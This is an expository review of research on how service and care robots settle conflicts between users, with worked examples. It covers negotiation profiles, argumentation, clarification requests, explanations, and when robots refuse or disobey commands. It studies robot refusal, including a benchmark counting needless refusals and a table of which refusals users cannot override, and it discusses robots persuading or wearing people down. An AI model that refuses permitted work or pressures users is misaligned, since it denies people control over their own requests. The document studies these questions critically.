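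As with RobEthiChor, the researchers derived the expected outcomes from the same profiles and conditions, so the match shows only that the software applies its rule correctly.

They also measured the time from the interruption to the decision for larger, randomly generated profiles. Apart from a few outliers, it ranged from about 1 second with 10 dispositions and a tenth of the conditions true to between 1.4 and 1.6 seconds with 100 dispositions and every condition true. Starting the components for the interrupting user's data took about 1 second of this, so the bargaining itself usually took at most about half a second.

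RobEthiChor took 11.5 seconds for a negotiation of the largest size on its robots' own computers. Self-negotiation is faster partly because it sends no offers over a network, but it also ran on a laptop much more powerful than those computers.

### Adding up grades

Adding grades, like adding costs, lets several weak claims beat a strong one. Suppose a user gives 5 to people in an emergency and 2 each to people who are elderly, tired or carrying heavy bags. A tired elderly man with heavy bags scores 6, so he goes ahead of someone with an emergency, who scores 5. The user may have meant that an emergency comes before everything else, but she can't express that on a scale that stops at 5. A lexicographic order would respect her wish, though it would still be rigid.

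The sum also depends on how designers divide up people's needs. If Bob has severe arthritis, he might truthfully tick "elderly", "disabled" and "health conditions". His score in Alice's profile then rises from 2 to 9, above her 7, although a single illness accounts for two of the three ticks. A combined box for illness and disability would have given him a lower score. Reichert and colleagues worry that designers may build their own ethical beliefs into the list of dispositions, and recommend involving ethicists or groups of users in writing it. That could produce a better list, but the robot would still count overlapping conditions twice.

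The two published stopping rules also give different results for Bob's three conditions. His first two conditions score at most 7 in Alice's profile, which only ties with her own score. Alice has just two conditions, so under the newer rule the robot stops negotiating when it rejects Bob's second offer, and Alice keeps the robot. Under the older rule, which Memon and colleagues gave for RobEthiChor, Alice's side would reply with an empty offer instead, and Bob's third offer would then score 9 and win him the robot. The software that Reichert and colleagues tested may follow the older rule, but a robot built from the newer formula would sometimes go to the wrong person by the system's own standard.

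### False claims

Suppose Bob is healthy but ticks "disabled" and "health conditions". If the robot considers all his conditions, he gets it. The lie raises his score from 2 to 9 in Alice's profile and from 4 to 10 in his own, so his side no longer gives way to Alice's 8.

Reichert and colleagues respond that the robot uses predefined categories of emergency. It checks some against outside evidence, for example by scanning a boarding pass when someone claims to be late for a flight, and infers others from its sensors. Beyond that, the researchers assume that users cooperate and trust the robot.

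These checks work better for some conditions than others. A camera can detect a small child, but neither a camera nor a boarding pass can confirm pain or a fear of crowds. Alice gives her highest grade to health conditions, which are among the hardest to verify without asking for medical records. For cases where the robot cannot assume users are honest, Reichert and colleagues propose future systems that estimate how likely an unverified claim is to be true. This would deter some liars but disadvantage honest people with invisible illnesses. If the robot halved the value of unverified claims, a real health condition would count for 2.5 in Alice's profile, less than a visible child at 4.

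Honest people can also lose out if they keep a condition private, because the robot leaves it out of the calculation. Someone who doesn't want to reveal an illness may have to choose between their privacy and the robot's help.

### Three or more users

Reichert and colleagues write in their abstract that the framework supports negotiation among many users, but they present and test it only for pairs. They propose running several two-person negotiations and combining the results, but do not specify how to combine them. In their example of a hard case, several people who interrupt the robot agree on which of them should go first, but the current user disagrees.

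Results for pairs of people can also form a cycle. In this invented example, three people each have one condition, and each row shows one person's grades.

| Whose profile | Injured people | Elderly people | People with a small child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured visitor | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Elderly visitor | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Parent with a small child | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The injured visitor would give way to the parent, the parent to the elderly visitor, and the elderly visitor to the injured one. Whomever the robot chooses, that person would lose a negotiation with one of the others. If the robot handled the requests one at a time, the result would depend on the order in which people approached it. Adding up the grades from all three profiles would not help either, because each condition totals 12. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in majority voting in the eighteenth century, and a robot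 with three users needs another rule to break them.

### Weighing reasons instead of people

Self-negotiation scores people by category, so it cannot account for a reason that applies only to the decision at hand. Civit (2026), in *Learning Preferences and Resolving Conflicts in Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, objects that merging people's values into a single number discards the reasoning behind them. Civit instead proposes gradual argumentation, which represents each reason as an argument with a numerical strength. Arguments can support or attack each other, and the robot chooses the option that ends up strongest.

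In *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025) apply the method to conflicts between a caregiver and a care recipient. Their robot takes older people through a frailty assessment with balance and walking tests. If a test goes wrong, one user may want to repeat it while the other wants to stop. The researchers collected likely arguments from healthcare professionals and care recipients. Before the session, both users select the arguments they agree with, and the robot adds its own observations during the tests.

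Each argument starts with a base score $\tau$ between 0 and 1. The robot adds up the strengths of its supporters, subtracts the strengths of its attackers, and calls the result $E$. The argument's final strength is

$$\sigma = \begin{cases} \tau + (1-\tau)\,\dfrac{E^2}{1+E^2} & \text{if } E > 0 \\[2ex] \tau - \tau\,\dfrac{E^2}{1+E^2} & \text{if } E \le 0 \end{cases}$$

In one example, the caregiver gives two arguments for repeating failed tests, that the robot sometimes measures badly and that people deserve a second chance. The care recipient gives one argument against, that she is short of time. The three arguments and the two options all have a base score of 0.5. For "repeat", $E$ is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives a strength of 0.6. "Do not repeat" has a strength of 0.4, so the robot plans to repeat any failed test.

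The care recipient then loses her balance. This observation strengthens another argument, that she may be at risk of falling, from 0.5 to 0.6. For "repeat", $E$ is now 1 − 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. The strength of "repeat" falls to 0.495, below the 0.505 for "do not repeat", so the robot changes its decision. RobEthiChor and self-negotiation could use the same observation only if it activated a disposition in a profile.

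But this method also adds up the arguments. If the caregiver selected a third argument for repeating, again with a base score of 0.5, the strengths would be about 0.57 for repeating and 0.43 for stopping, so the robot would repeat the test even though it had detected a risk of falling.

Civit and colleagues calculated the decision for every possible combination of arguments, with all base scores at 0.5. The table shows the results when the robot has detected a risk of falling.

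| Who wants to repeat the test | Robot repeats | Robot does not repeat | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care recipient | 0.0% | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| Caregiver | 11.7% | 85.4% | 2.9% |

These figures are shares of combinations, and they don't predict how often each result would occur in a clinic. They do show that the risk of falling usually decides the outcome but can be outweighed. Designers can make the robot more cautious by raising the base score of the argument about falling.

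The care recipient's refusal isn't a veto either. If she said she felt unsafe instead of short of time, the first example would still favour repeating by 0.6 to 0.4. The framework even lets the robot weaken her argument if she has not reported very bad physical health in the questionnaire. Participants in Zhong and Schmiedel's nursing-home study agreed that a resident who refuses has the final say. To follow their view, a robot would have to rule out any option the resident refuses and use the arguments only to decide whether to try persuasion.

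Civit and colleagues mention two further dangers. Designers might give a caregiver's health arguments higher base scores because she has more expertise, which could improve decisions but systematically override the care recipient's autonomy. Users might also manipulate the result by misstating their scores. In another example, a caregiver with a full waiting room gives a score of 0.9 to her argument against repeating. When patients cancel, she honestly lowers it to 0.6, and the robot switches to repeating. She could have prevented the switch by leaving the score at 0.9. Civit and colleagues propose a safety layer to detect such manipulation but have not built one.

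*From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (Civit, Rago and colleagues, 2026) lets users rank arguments and mark where one matters "much more" than the next, because few people could say whether an argument deserves 0.6 or 0.9. A formula then turns the ranking into base scores, with larger gaps for stronger preferences. In the paper's example, a robot must decide whether to feed someone slowly or fast. The user cares much more about safety than about relaxation, and somewhat more about relaxation than about enjoyment. If "much more" means a gap three times as large as "somewhat more", and the scores run from 0.2 to 0.8, safety gets 0.8, relaxation 0.35 and enjoyment 0.2. With these scores the robot feeds the user slowly, whereas with equal scores it would feed them fast.

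Users can give an ordering more easily than a set of grades, and "much more" records a difference that a scale from 1 to 5 can hide. But the designer still has to choose the range and the formula for combining strengths. Across 30,000 random combinations of orderings and settings, two common formulas agreed on at least 96% of decisions, while a third agreed with them on only 81% to 85%. The same ordering can therefore lead to different decisions, depending on a technical choice the user never sees. Minor reasons can also still add up to more than a major one, as when three arguments at 0.35 are set against one at 0.8.

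Argumentation may be most useful for letting people challenge a decision, because the robot can calculate how much each argument contributed to it. When every argument in the caregiver's case was active, the risk of falling shifted each option's strength by about 0.15, while most arguments that affected the options only through other arguments shifted it by about 0.01. A care recipient who learned this would know which point to dispute. The robot doesn't yet turn these figures into explanations, and Civit still plans to test the methods with users. In the planned system, a robot could warn people of a decision it expects to make and wait for them to confirm it. The existing framework already lets the robot ask users for more information when two options tie.

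## Asking, explaining and refusing: how a robot consults its user during a task

A robot may talk to its user when two options tie, when it is unsure what a command means, or when it understands the command but expects harm. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) describe a passenger who orders a driverless taxi to make an illegal U-turn because they need to get to a hospital. The taxi could ask how urgent the trip is, explain that the turn is illegal, or propose a legal turn at the next junction. It could also bargain, offering a quicker route if the passenger will walk the last stretch, or refuse.

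Asking, explaining and refusing all let the user respond, but they leave the user with different amounts of control over the decision. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) classifies disobedience by how much autonomy a machine has. A robot with little autonomy interrupts to ask about an ambiguous instruction. One with more autonomy may ignore the user's input or take back control, and a fully autonomous machine could reject its mission.

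### Asking what the user meant

The respondents in Moon's elevator survey wanted a robot with urgent mail to start a conversation, but Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, show that asking a question can give the wrong impression. Suppose someone tells a robot to punch "the student" when two students are in the room. Most robots that can ask for clarification do so as soon as they detect an ambiguity, before any moral check, so this one asks which student. When the person picks one, the robot refuses. But people normally ask for a detail only if the answer matters, so by asking, the robot has already implied that it might have punched the other student.

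In earlier experiments by the same researchers, people who watched such an exchange became more likely to think the robot would consider the act permissible. They also rated the act itself as more permissible.

Jackson and Williams's remedy is to do the moral check first. The robot lists the possible meanings of the command and simulates carrying out each one. It sets aside any that would require a forbidden action, lead to a forbidden state or be impossible. Its reply depends on how many meanings remain:

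- If none remain, it explains why it cannot do any of them.
- If one remains, it says that it assumes the person meant that one, and starts.
- If several remain, it asks which of those the person meant.

A robot asked to get "the vase" may see a plastic vase and one too fragile for it to handle. It tells the user that it will get the plastic one, explains why it can't get the other, and sets off.

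Jackson and Williams tested the method with 80 people in the United States, who each watched one of two videos. In both, a person alone in an office asks Pepper, a humanoid robot, to steal the cash box. Pepper either asks whether the person means the green box or the red one, or replies that it cannot steal either because stealing is forbidden. People who saw the refusal rated the theft as less permissible than those who saw the question, and were more convinced that the robot would consider it wrong. For viewers' own judgments, the data fitted the predicted difference about 19 times better than no difference. For their views of the robot's judgment, the fit was about 13,000 times better. Nobody watched the request without a reply, so the refusal could have strengthened the norm against stealing, or the question could have weakened it.

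The method works only if the list of possible meanings is short. "Take the thing to the place" could have thousands of meanings, too many to simulate or read out. The robot may also miss the right meaning, for example if the person wanted a third vase that it couldn't see. The method's moral check covers only outright prohibitions, so it would not help a robot decide whether to ask its passenger about letting someone else use the elevator first.

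### Explaining a plan by comparing it with another

Users sometimes doubt a plan the robot has proposed. Krarup and colleagues' altered planning models let a robot answer questions of the form "Why A rather than B?" with a contrastive explanation, which compares the robot's plan with an alternative the user suggests. The user also names an ethical principle, and the system works out how that principle applies to both plans.

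Krarup and colleagues illustrate this with the lever version of the trolley problem. A railway conductor has a planner that follows the do-no-harm principle, and it recommends leaving the lever alone. The conductor asks why he should leave it rather than pull it, and selects the do-no-harm principle. The system then answers in five steps:

1. It adds two constraints to the planning model: the plan must include pulling the lever, and it must satisfy the do-no-harm principle.
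2. The planner finds no such plan, because pulling the lever causes a death.
3. The system drops the ethical constraint but keeps the conductor's suggestion, and the planner returns a plan that pulls the lever.
4. The system tests both plans against the principle and identifies the facts that decide each verdict.
5. It combines the verdicts into an explanation. Leaving the lever is permissible because the conductor's action does not cause the five deaths. Pulling it is impermissible because his action would cause the one death.

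The conductor isn't satisfied, so he repeats the question and selects utilitarianism. This time the planner finds a plan that includes pulling the lever and satisfies the principle. The system explains that pulling is permissible because saving five lives is better than saving one. The conductor agrees and pulls the lever.

The fourth step takes some care when a plan has several faults. If a plan contains two bad actions, either one makes it impermissible under deontology. The system can name both, because the user would have to remove both to make the plan acceptable.

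This procedure gives the user more say than a stored profile, since he can examine a particular plan and change the principle behind it. But he can keep trying principles until one permits what he already wanted to do. Krarup and colleagues borrow an example from the film *Robot & Frank*, in which a retired jewel thief enlists his robot carer in a burglary to impress the woman he loves. If Frank's principle is to maximise utility and impressing her is given enough utility, the burglary is permissible. The explanation would show Frank that the result depends on the value given to impressing her, but it would not stop him.

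The second explanation in the railway example is also incomplete. It uses the do-no-harm principle to justify leaving the lever alone and utilitarianism to justify pulling it, but omits that utilitarianism forbids leaving it alone. A conductor who wanted to know where the principles conflict would have to ask again.

Krarup and colleagues tested the explanations in an online study of 300 people. They analysed 245 responses after excluding anyone who took less than 3 minutes or more than 30. Each participant read about the lever case, then a robot's verdict with an explanation based on deontology, utilitarianism or the do-no-harm principle. Three of the six explanations were contrastive and also covered the option of not pulling the lever. Participants then predicted how the same robot would judge pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

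Participants who had read the utilitarian explanation thought the robot more likely to approve of pushing the man than did those who had read either of the other explanations, as the principles imply. Participants must have used the robot's reasons as well as its verdict, because they expected the deontological and utilitarian robots to disagree about pushing the man even though both permitted pulling the lever.

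The contrastive explanations had slightly stronger effects than the other kind, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may work out the missing half of the comparison themselves. Each group had only about 40 people, so the study could also have missed a modest advantage. The study supports giving reasons, but participants read one fixed explanation and could not ask questions or suggest plans, so it didn't test the back-and-forth that the system was built for.

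### When to refuse

An explanation may not resolve the disagreement, and the robot then has to decide whether to obey. Briggs, Williams and colleagues, in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, argue that refusing often helps the user because it brings a misunderstanding to light. They use five conditions, proposed by Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, that a robot should check before accepting a command:

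- **Knowledge:** it knows how to do the task.
- **Capacity:** it is physically able to do it.
- **Priority and timing:** it can do it now.
- **Role and obligation:** its role obliges it to do this for this person.
- **Permissibility:** doing it would not violate a norm.

The first three are uncontroversial. Briggs and colleagues defend the others with examples of robots that lack them. One robot follows a stranger in the street because he tells it to. Another is supposed to stay in the common area of a care home but leaves when a resident asks for help in her room. A third, asked by a building contractor for one more plank, rips one off the neighbour's fence.

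The robot can also use the conditions to explain a refusal, by reporting which one failed. In a demonstration, a person told a small Nao robot on a desk to walk forward. It agreed and set off, but its sonar detected the edge of the desk, so it stopped and said that there was no support ahead. When the person repeated the command, the robot had stored this fact and refused before moving because walking was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, so the robot no longer predicted harm and walked forward.

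The user supplied a missing fact that a stored profile could not have provided, and the robot changed its decision. But the robot accepted the user's promise without checking it. That is tolerable when the only risk is the robot falling off the desk, and much less tolerable when someone promises to catch a frail patient.

The demonstration does not address what should happen if the user insists. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a robot should justify every refusal and that the user should have the last word in some cases. They sort the cases as follows.

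| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | no |
| It is unsafe for the user | yes |
| It is unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | no |
| It is unsafe for the robot | in an emergency |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | yes |
| It is inefficient | in an emergency |

A user can override a robot's refusal only if they have the authority to do so and accept liability for the result. If the robot refused because of a norm, the user must also understand that the action will violate it. Slavkovik and colleagues rule out overriding when other people are in danger because bystanders, such as workers near an industrial robot, cannot consent to the risk the way the robot's operator can.

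That argument seems right, but it also counts against another row of the table. One of their examples is an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails because doing so is immoral. According to the table, a user who accepted liability could make it send them, even though the recipients, like the workers, have not consented. Asking who bears the harm would be more consistent than asking whether the objection is about safety or ethics.

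The table lets users override a robot's refusal when the danger is to themselves, but this rule has a problem too. Suppose a robot guide dog refuses to cross on a green light because a driver is running the red. Slavkovik and colleagues say the owner should not be able to override this refusal. Their view is compatible with the rule if an override counts only when the user knows about the danger. A blind owner who says "go" because the light is green has not agreed to step in front of a car.

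### Whether people listen, and how to phrase it

A refusal that the user can override is useful only if people take it seriously. In experiments that Briggs and colleagues review, participants told a Nao robot to knock down towers of coloured soda cans. The robot had just finished building the red tower when the participants arrived. It knocked down the other towers without complaint but protested when told to knock down the red one. It showed increasing distress if the participant persisted, and gave in after three repeated requests.

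When the robot protested, nearly all the participants who had not left the red tower until last sent it to a different tower. Between a third and a half ended the task before the robot had made all its refusals. The results were similar when the robot had not built the tower itself, when it was not humanoid, and when it communicated by text.

These experiments show that people often back down when a robot objects, but not that they have good reasons for doing so. A hidden operator controlled the robots, which did no moral reasoning, and knocking over soda cans harms nobody. Participants may have responded to the robots' apparent distress, which a robot could also display when making a bad objection.

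The wording of a refusal also affects how people react. Briggs and colleagues explain this with politeness theory, in which "face" is the public self-image that people want to protect. A moral refusal threatens face by showing disapproval of what the person wants and by getting in the way of it. They expected people to prefer refusals whose harshness matched how wrong the request was.

In one study, 58 people watched videos of a Pepper robot teaching two humans the board game Battleship. One player leaves the room, and the other asks the robot either for a hint or to check whether there is money in the absent player's wallet. The robot responds with either a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke that tells the player the request is wrong. Every participant saw both responses to both requests.

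Participants found the rebuke too harsh for the request for a hint, and the robot's likeability clearly dropped. They may also have found the question too mild for the request about the wallet, but the evidence for this was weaker, and likeability did not drop significantly. A robot that isn't sure how serious a request is should therefore probably start with the milder wording, at least if the goal is to stay on good terms with the user.

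Likeability is a doubtful aim, though. In a second study with 118 participants, the researchers varied whether the robot and the person giving the command appeared male or female. After a strong refusal, men liked the male robot more and the female robot less. Participants also thought the robot was too polite when it refused a man. A designer who adjusted refusals to please users could reproduce a prejudice by making female-presenting robots more deferential.

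Briggs and colleagues expect that a robot's refusals will need to be brief when time is short and direct when someone could be seriously hurt. They cite research in which very polite wording was less persuasive in health care. They also warn against leaving the wording to a neural language model that does not explicitly represent how listeners will interpret it. Their example is GPT-3. Later models are much better at judging tone, but a designer still can't check in advance every way such a model might phrase a refusal.

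### A benchmark for disobedience

Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, built a simulation for testing when robots refuse and how they do it. Their Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark gives a simulated robot a series of commands, some of them risky. The robot can respond to each one in seven ways:

1. comply;
2. refuse without explanation;
3. refuse and explain;
4. refuse, explain and express concern (an "empathic" refusal);
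5. refuse, explain and suggest a safer option (a "constructive" refusal);
6. ask for clarification;
7. propose an alternative without refusing.

The robot has only an imprecise estimate of each command's risk, and asking for clarification halves the typical error. It also receives a refusal threshold, which depends on its simulated user:

$$\tau = \tau_0 + c_{\text{trust}}(1-\text{trust}) + c_{\text{val}}(1-v)$$

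Here $\tau_0$ is a starting value, normally 0.5, $\text{trust}$ is how much the user trusts the robot, and $v$ is how positive the user feels. The two $c$ terms set how much trust and mood matter, and the program keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Kuzmenko and Shvai write that low trust or a bad mood raises the threshold and so makes refusal more likely. But their simple rule-based robots refuse when the risk exceeds the threshold, so a higher threshold makes refusal less likely. Suppose both $c$ terms are 0.2. With a happy, trusting user, the threshold is 0.5, and the robot refuses a command with a risk of 0.6. If trust and mood both fall to 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.7 and the robot obeys the same command. Reversing the signs would fix this, but the robot's decision would still depend on the user's mood, even though carrying boiling oil past a child is equally dangerous whatever mood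 the user is in.

In the simulation, a robot that always complied caused harm on 70.2% of risky commands, and one that refused commands above a fixed level of risk caused harm on 25.8%. Robots that learned by trial and error did much better. The table covers four of these: a standard version, one that remembers earlier steps, one that blocks compliance when risk is high, and one trained to stay within a limit on violations. The stress tests introduced new kinds of users and changes in conditions, such as less accurate risk estimates.

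| Learning robot | Harm, familiar users | Harm, stress tests | Refusals per episode, familiar users | Refusals per episode, stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.7% | 9.9% | 14.2 | 27.9 |
| With memory | 1.9% | 11.4% | 16.6 | 25.5 |
| Blocks risky compliance | 1.3% | 8.3% | 15.6 | 31.2 |
| Limit on violations | 1.5% | 8.9% | 16.9 | 30.1 |

Kuzmenko and Shvai's figures show that blocking only reduces unsafe compliance, although their summary says it "eliminates" it. In the stress tests, all four robots refused far more often but still caused several times as much harm.

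When the standard robot could neither ask for clarification nor propose alternatives, harm rose from 1.7% to 5.0% with familiar users, and the robot became much worse at telling justified refusals from needless ones. Talking to the user therefore helped, but partly because the researchers had programmed every question to improve the risk estimate. A real user might misunderstand the question or answer incorrectly.

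To set some of the social values in the benchmark, Kuzmenko and Shvai asked 54 people, mostly aged 18 to 24 and living in Ukraine, to read ten short scenarios and rate one of three robot responses to each. In one scenario, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 2.84 for compliance, 6.11 for empathic refusals and 6.20 for constructive refusals. Participants judged constructive refusals the safest.

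The participants read text instead of interacting with a robot, and every request was clearly dangerous. The ratings show that people prefer a considerate refusal to obvious recklessness, but not how they react when a robot refuses without good cause or favors one reasonable value over another. Participants also rated only three of the seven responses. They did not rate a plain refusal, a request for clarification or an alternative proposed without refusing, so the ratings don't support the benchmark's assumptions about how these affect users.

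### Bargaining over who does what

Proposing an alternative becomes bargaining when the user can make a counter-offer. *Negotiation of assignation plans in human-robot team task scheduling* (Fuster Pala, Dalmasso Blanch and colleagues, 2025), from a group at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya in Barcelona, describes a system that lets a person and a robot negotiate how to divide a shared job. A PDDL model contains the tasks, the constraints and both sides' preferences. The planner searches for a division of work that balances the robot's effort, the person's effort and the success of the job. A language component interprets what the person says about their preferences, and the robot uses this in its next proposal.

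The two sides take turns making offers, as in RobEthiChor, but the person answers for themselves. The robot concedes along an S-shaped curve, so it gives up little at first, more in the middle of the negotiation, and little again near its limit. Suppose a person and a robot have to move boxes and label them. The robot might first propose an even split of both tasks. If the person says that lifting hurts their back, the robot could offer to do most of the lifting, and later all of it, while the person does the labelling, which is a kind of trade that RobEthiChor's robots could not make.

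Fuster Pala and colleagues tested the system's effectiveness, fairness and adaptability by having untrained volunteers interact with the robot. In earlier work, Dalmasso, Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues used an online survey to study how the presentation of a plan and the setting of a negotiation affect people's perceptions. In *Dealing with On-Line Human-Robot Negotiations in Hierarchical Agent-based Task Planner*, Sebastiani, Lallement and colleagues worked on negotiating a shared plan while it is under way.

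*Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) describes a similar system from another group, which lets a person and a robot discuss in ordinary speech who will do each step. The system balances effort against the chance of success. In a trial, 18 people did three household tasks with a TIAGo robot, and most preferred this system to one that relied on a language model alone.

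In these trials, people bargained with physical robots, so the results are better evidence about live consultation than those from videos or written scenarios. But the bargaining was mainly about effort. Dividing work fairly is a moral matter because it is part of treating someone well, but a shared job rarely requires either side to give up a principle. A system that treats all preferences alike could also miss moral differences between the reasons for them. "Lifting hurts my back" and "lifting bores me" might produce the same offer, although only the first gives the robot a strong reason to take the heavy boxes.

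### What asking costs

Sometimes a robot has to act without waiting for its user's answer. The robot guide dog has to stop before its owner has heard an explanation. In another example, from Slavkovik and colleagues, a patient asks a nurse robot for water while someone nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest. The robot should go to the person in danger at once and explain later.

Even when there is time, questions are a burden. Jackson and Williams considered making their robot wait for confirmation when only one permissible meaning remained. They decided against it because it would slow the robot down and annoy people who had meant the permissible option all along, though they would accept the delay where a wrong guess could do serious damage. Their reasoning amounts to a simple rule, which is to ask if

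$$p\,L > c$$

where $p$ is the probability that the answer would change the plan, $L$ is the loss that the change would avoid, and $c$ is the cost of asking. If there is a 5% chance that a user would object to a plan, and going ahead against their wishes would cost 40 points, a question is worth up to 2 points of inconvenience. That may justify interrupting someone who is reading but not waking them up. The cost also rises with each interruption, since a user who has answered 20 questions in a day may start to say yes without listening.

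Slavkovik and colleagues likewise want robots to question commands only when there is reason to. A designer could give the robot a fixed list of suspect commands or people, which is simple but easily misses cases. The robot could instead run its checks when triggered, for example by a command that interrupts another task. Or it could check a random sample of commands and learn which kinds tend to cause problems, although it would obey some harmful ones while learning.

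Some users cannot answer because they may be unconscious, confused or unable to speak the robot's language. A relative or caregiver could answer for them, but the nursing-home interviews showed how far caregivers' priorities can differ from residents'. Users also cannot consent for other people. At the airport elevator, Alice can tell her robot that she is willing to wait, but she cannot agree on Bob's behalf that he should miss his flight.

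The user's answer may also depend on how hard the robot pushes. Participants in the ACCOMPANY groups worried about being worn down, and the soda-can experiments suggest that a robot's protests and displays of distress change what people do. *An Adaptive Emotion-Aware Strategy for Human-Agent Negotiation* (2025) describes a humanoid robot that reads people's emotional cues and adjusts its offers to them. In a study with 28 people, it got better results for itself and reached agreement faster than a robot with a simpler strategy. The combined result for both sides also improved and participants were no less satisfied, so the robot's gain may not have come at their expense.

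The same skill at persuasion would be more worrying in a robot trying to get a patient to accept a treatment or give up a place in a queue. The patient's satisfaction would be a poor safeguard, because people who have been skilfully persuaded may be content. Researchers have also found that people sometimes conform to robots' opinions, so a robot may influence the answer just by stating its view. A designer could reduce the pressure by having the robot ask before it recommends anything, give its reasons once, and treat a second "no" as final unless someone else is in danger.

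## The designs compared on one care-home case

A robot can follow a simple rule when one person says no, but it needs more than that when two people want different things from it at once. The case below shows how each design would behave. The case and its numbers are invented, but care homes face similar situations every day.

At 8:00 p.m., a robot is taking Irene her medicine, which is due now. As it passes Walter's open door, he asks it to help him to the toilet. Giving Irene her medicine takes 6 minutes, including the walk to her room. Helping Walter takes 10. If the robot goes to Irene first, Walter waits 6 minutes. If it helps Walter first, Irene gets her medicine at 8:16 instead of 8:06. The only nurse on duty is busy with another resident but can answer a short question by radio.

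### Two residents and one robot

An action filter such as Arkin's governor needs a list of rules and the facts the rules refer to. Suppose the rules oblige the robot to deliver medicine and to help residents who ask, and forbid only obvious dangers. The controller proposes going on to Irene. The filter allows this because it meets an obligation and breaks no prohibition, but it would have allowed helping Walter too. The robot therefore does whatever its controller proposed, which is probably to finish the current task. A stricter designer might forbid both late medicine and leaving anyone waiting for the toilet. The filter would then block both actions, and the robot would do nothing while both residents waited.

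A consequence engine must predict what each resident will do. Suppose it scores the pain Irene will feel if her medicine is late as 2, and the danger of Walter, who is unsteady, walking to the toilet alone as 6. If the simulator predicts that Walter will soon get up, going to Irene first scores 6 and helping him first scores 2, so the robot helps him. If it predicts that he will stay in his chair, going to Irene first scores 0, so the robot goes to her first. Walter may then wet himself, which is humiliating but not dangerous, so the score doesn't include it. The engine could also change its prediction each time Walter shifted in his seat, and the robot might dither as the e-puck did.

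A planner that ranks whole plans can account for timing. Suppose its designer lists three values in order of priority and assumes in the model that Walter will stay seated.

| Value, in order of priority | Irene first | Walter first |
|---|---|---|
| No resident risks a fall | satisfied | satisfied |
| Medicine arrives within 10 minutes of the time it is due | satisfied | violated |
| Nobody waits more than 5 minutes for the toilet | violated | satisfied |

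The plans tie on falls, so the robot chooses by the value about medicine and goes to Irene. This choice depends as much on the 10-minute limit as on the order of the values. If this medicine can safely be 20 minutes late and the designer sets the limit to 20, helping Walter first satisfies all three values, so they no longer conflict.

A planner that adds up penalties could make the opposite choice from the same facts. If each minute of waiting adds 1 point for Irene and 3 for Walter, going to Irene first gives 6 + 18 = 24 points. Helping Walter first gives 16, all from Irene's wait, so the robot chooses the lower total and helps Walter first.

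A language model can choose without any scores. It receives camera images, Walter's words and whatever principles the home has put in its instructions. Its training covers much of everyday life, so it can take into account facts that nobody entered, such as how embarrassing it is to wait for the toilet. It might also propose an option that no designer listed, such as radioing the nurse. However, the home can't be sure that the model will follow its principles. If the manager has written that medicine comes first but the model tends to help whoever is asking, it may ignore the instruction, as the small models that Han and colleagues tested usually did.

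In profile-based negotiation, the robot bargains for both residents using grades they gave earlier. Irene and Walter might have these profiles:

| Give precedence to | Irene's grade | Walter's grade |
|---|---|---|
| people whose medicine is due | 3 | 4 |
| people who need the toilet | 4 | 3 |
| people who are unsteady on their feet | 2 | 2 |

Walter is interrupting, so his side makes the first offer, which is that he needs the toilet. This scores 4 in Irene's profile, and her own condition scores 3, so her side gives way and the robot helps Walter. If Irene had given 1 to both of Walter's conditions, his total would have been 2, her side would not have given way, and a first-come, first-served fallback rule would have sent the robot on to her. The scores would be the same even if her medicine were going to be an hour late.

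In live consultation, the robot asks before it chooses. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Walter can't wait, and leaving him would then mean a loss of 20 points. The robot asks when $p\,L > c$, so a question is justified if it causes less than 6 points of inconvenience, and taking a few seconds of Walter's time causes far less. Walter replies that he can't wait. The nurse says over the radio that the medicine can be half an hour late. The robot tells Irene it will be about 15 minutes, without saying who needs help or why, and goes to Walter.

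Those two answers supply facts that the other designs had to assume, namely how urgent Walter's need is and how late the medicine can be. The answers may still be unreliable, because some residents play down their needs to avoid being a burden. Even with accurate answers, the robot needs a rule for choosing when neither Walter nor the medicine can wait.

### When the resident refuses

Now suppose that Walter is asleep. The robot reaches Irene on time, and she says she doesn't want her medicine.

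Dignum, Dignum and colleagues describe this kind of conflict in *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures* as a general problem for a robot that looks after an older person. The robot should respect the user's privacy and freedom of choice, but also keep the user healthy by following the doctor's care plan. They observe that programmers often decide how a robot chooses between plans, sometimes just by the order they list them in a file.

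An action filter can forbid the robot to force medicine on anyone. That protects Irene from the worst outcome, but it leaves open whether the robot should try to persuade her, tell the nurse or go away.

A consequence engine does worse here than in the corridor. The engine on the e-pucks predicted only seconds ahead, and a missed dose may not cause harm for hours, so the engine would rate every option as equally safe. If a designer extended the prediction to cover that harm, the engine would favour whatever got the medicine into Irene, because its score includes harm to her health but not the loss of her freedom to refuse.

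Suppose a planner's values, in order, are that nobody gives Irene medicine against her will, that the nurse knows about any missed dose, and that Irene takes her medicine. If the planner compares leaving quietly with leaving and telling the nurse, it chooses to tell the nurse. But a third plan is to keep asking until Irene gives in. If the model counts medicine as voluntary whenever she swallows it herself, this plan satisfies all three values, so the planner chooses it. To prevent that, the designer has to define "against her will" to include wearing her down.

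Profile-based negotiation doesn't apply, because it settles conflicts between users and there is no second user here. The robot therefore has no offer to score. Irene's profile records whom she would let go ahead of her, and none of its grades concerns her right to refuse. Civit and colleagues' argumentation method could handle the case if the nurse took part as the other user, because it is designed for disagreements between caregivers and the people in their care.

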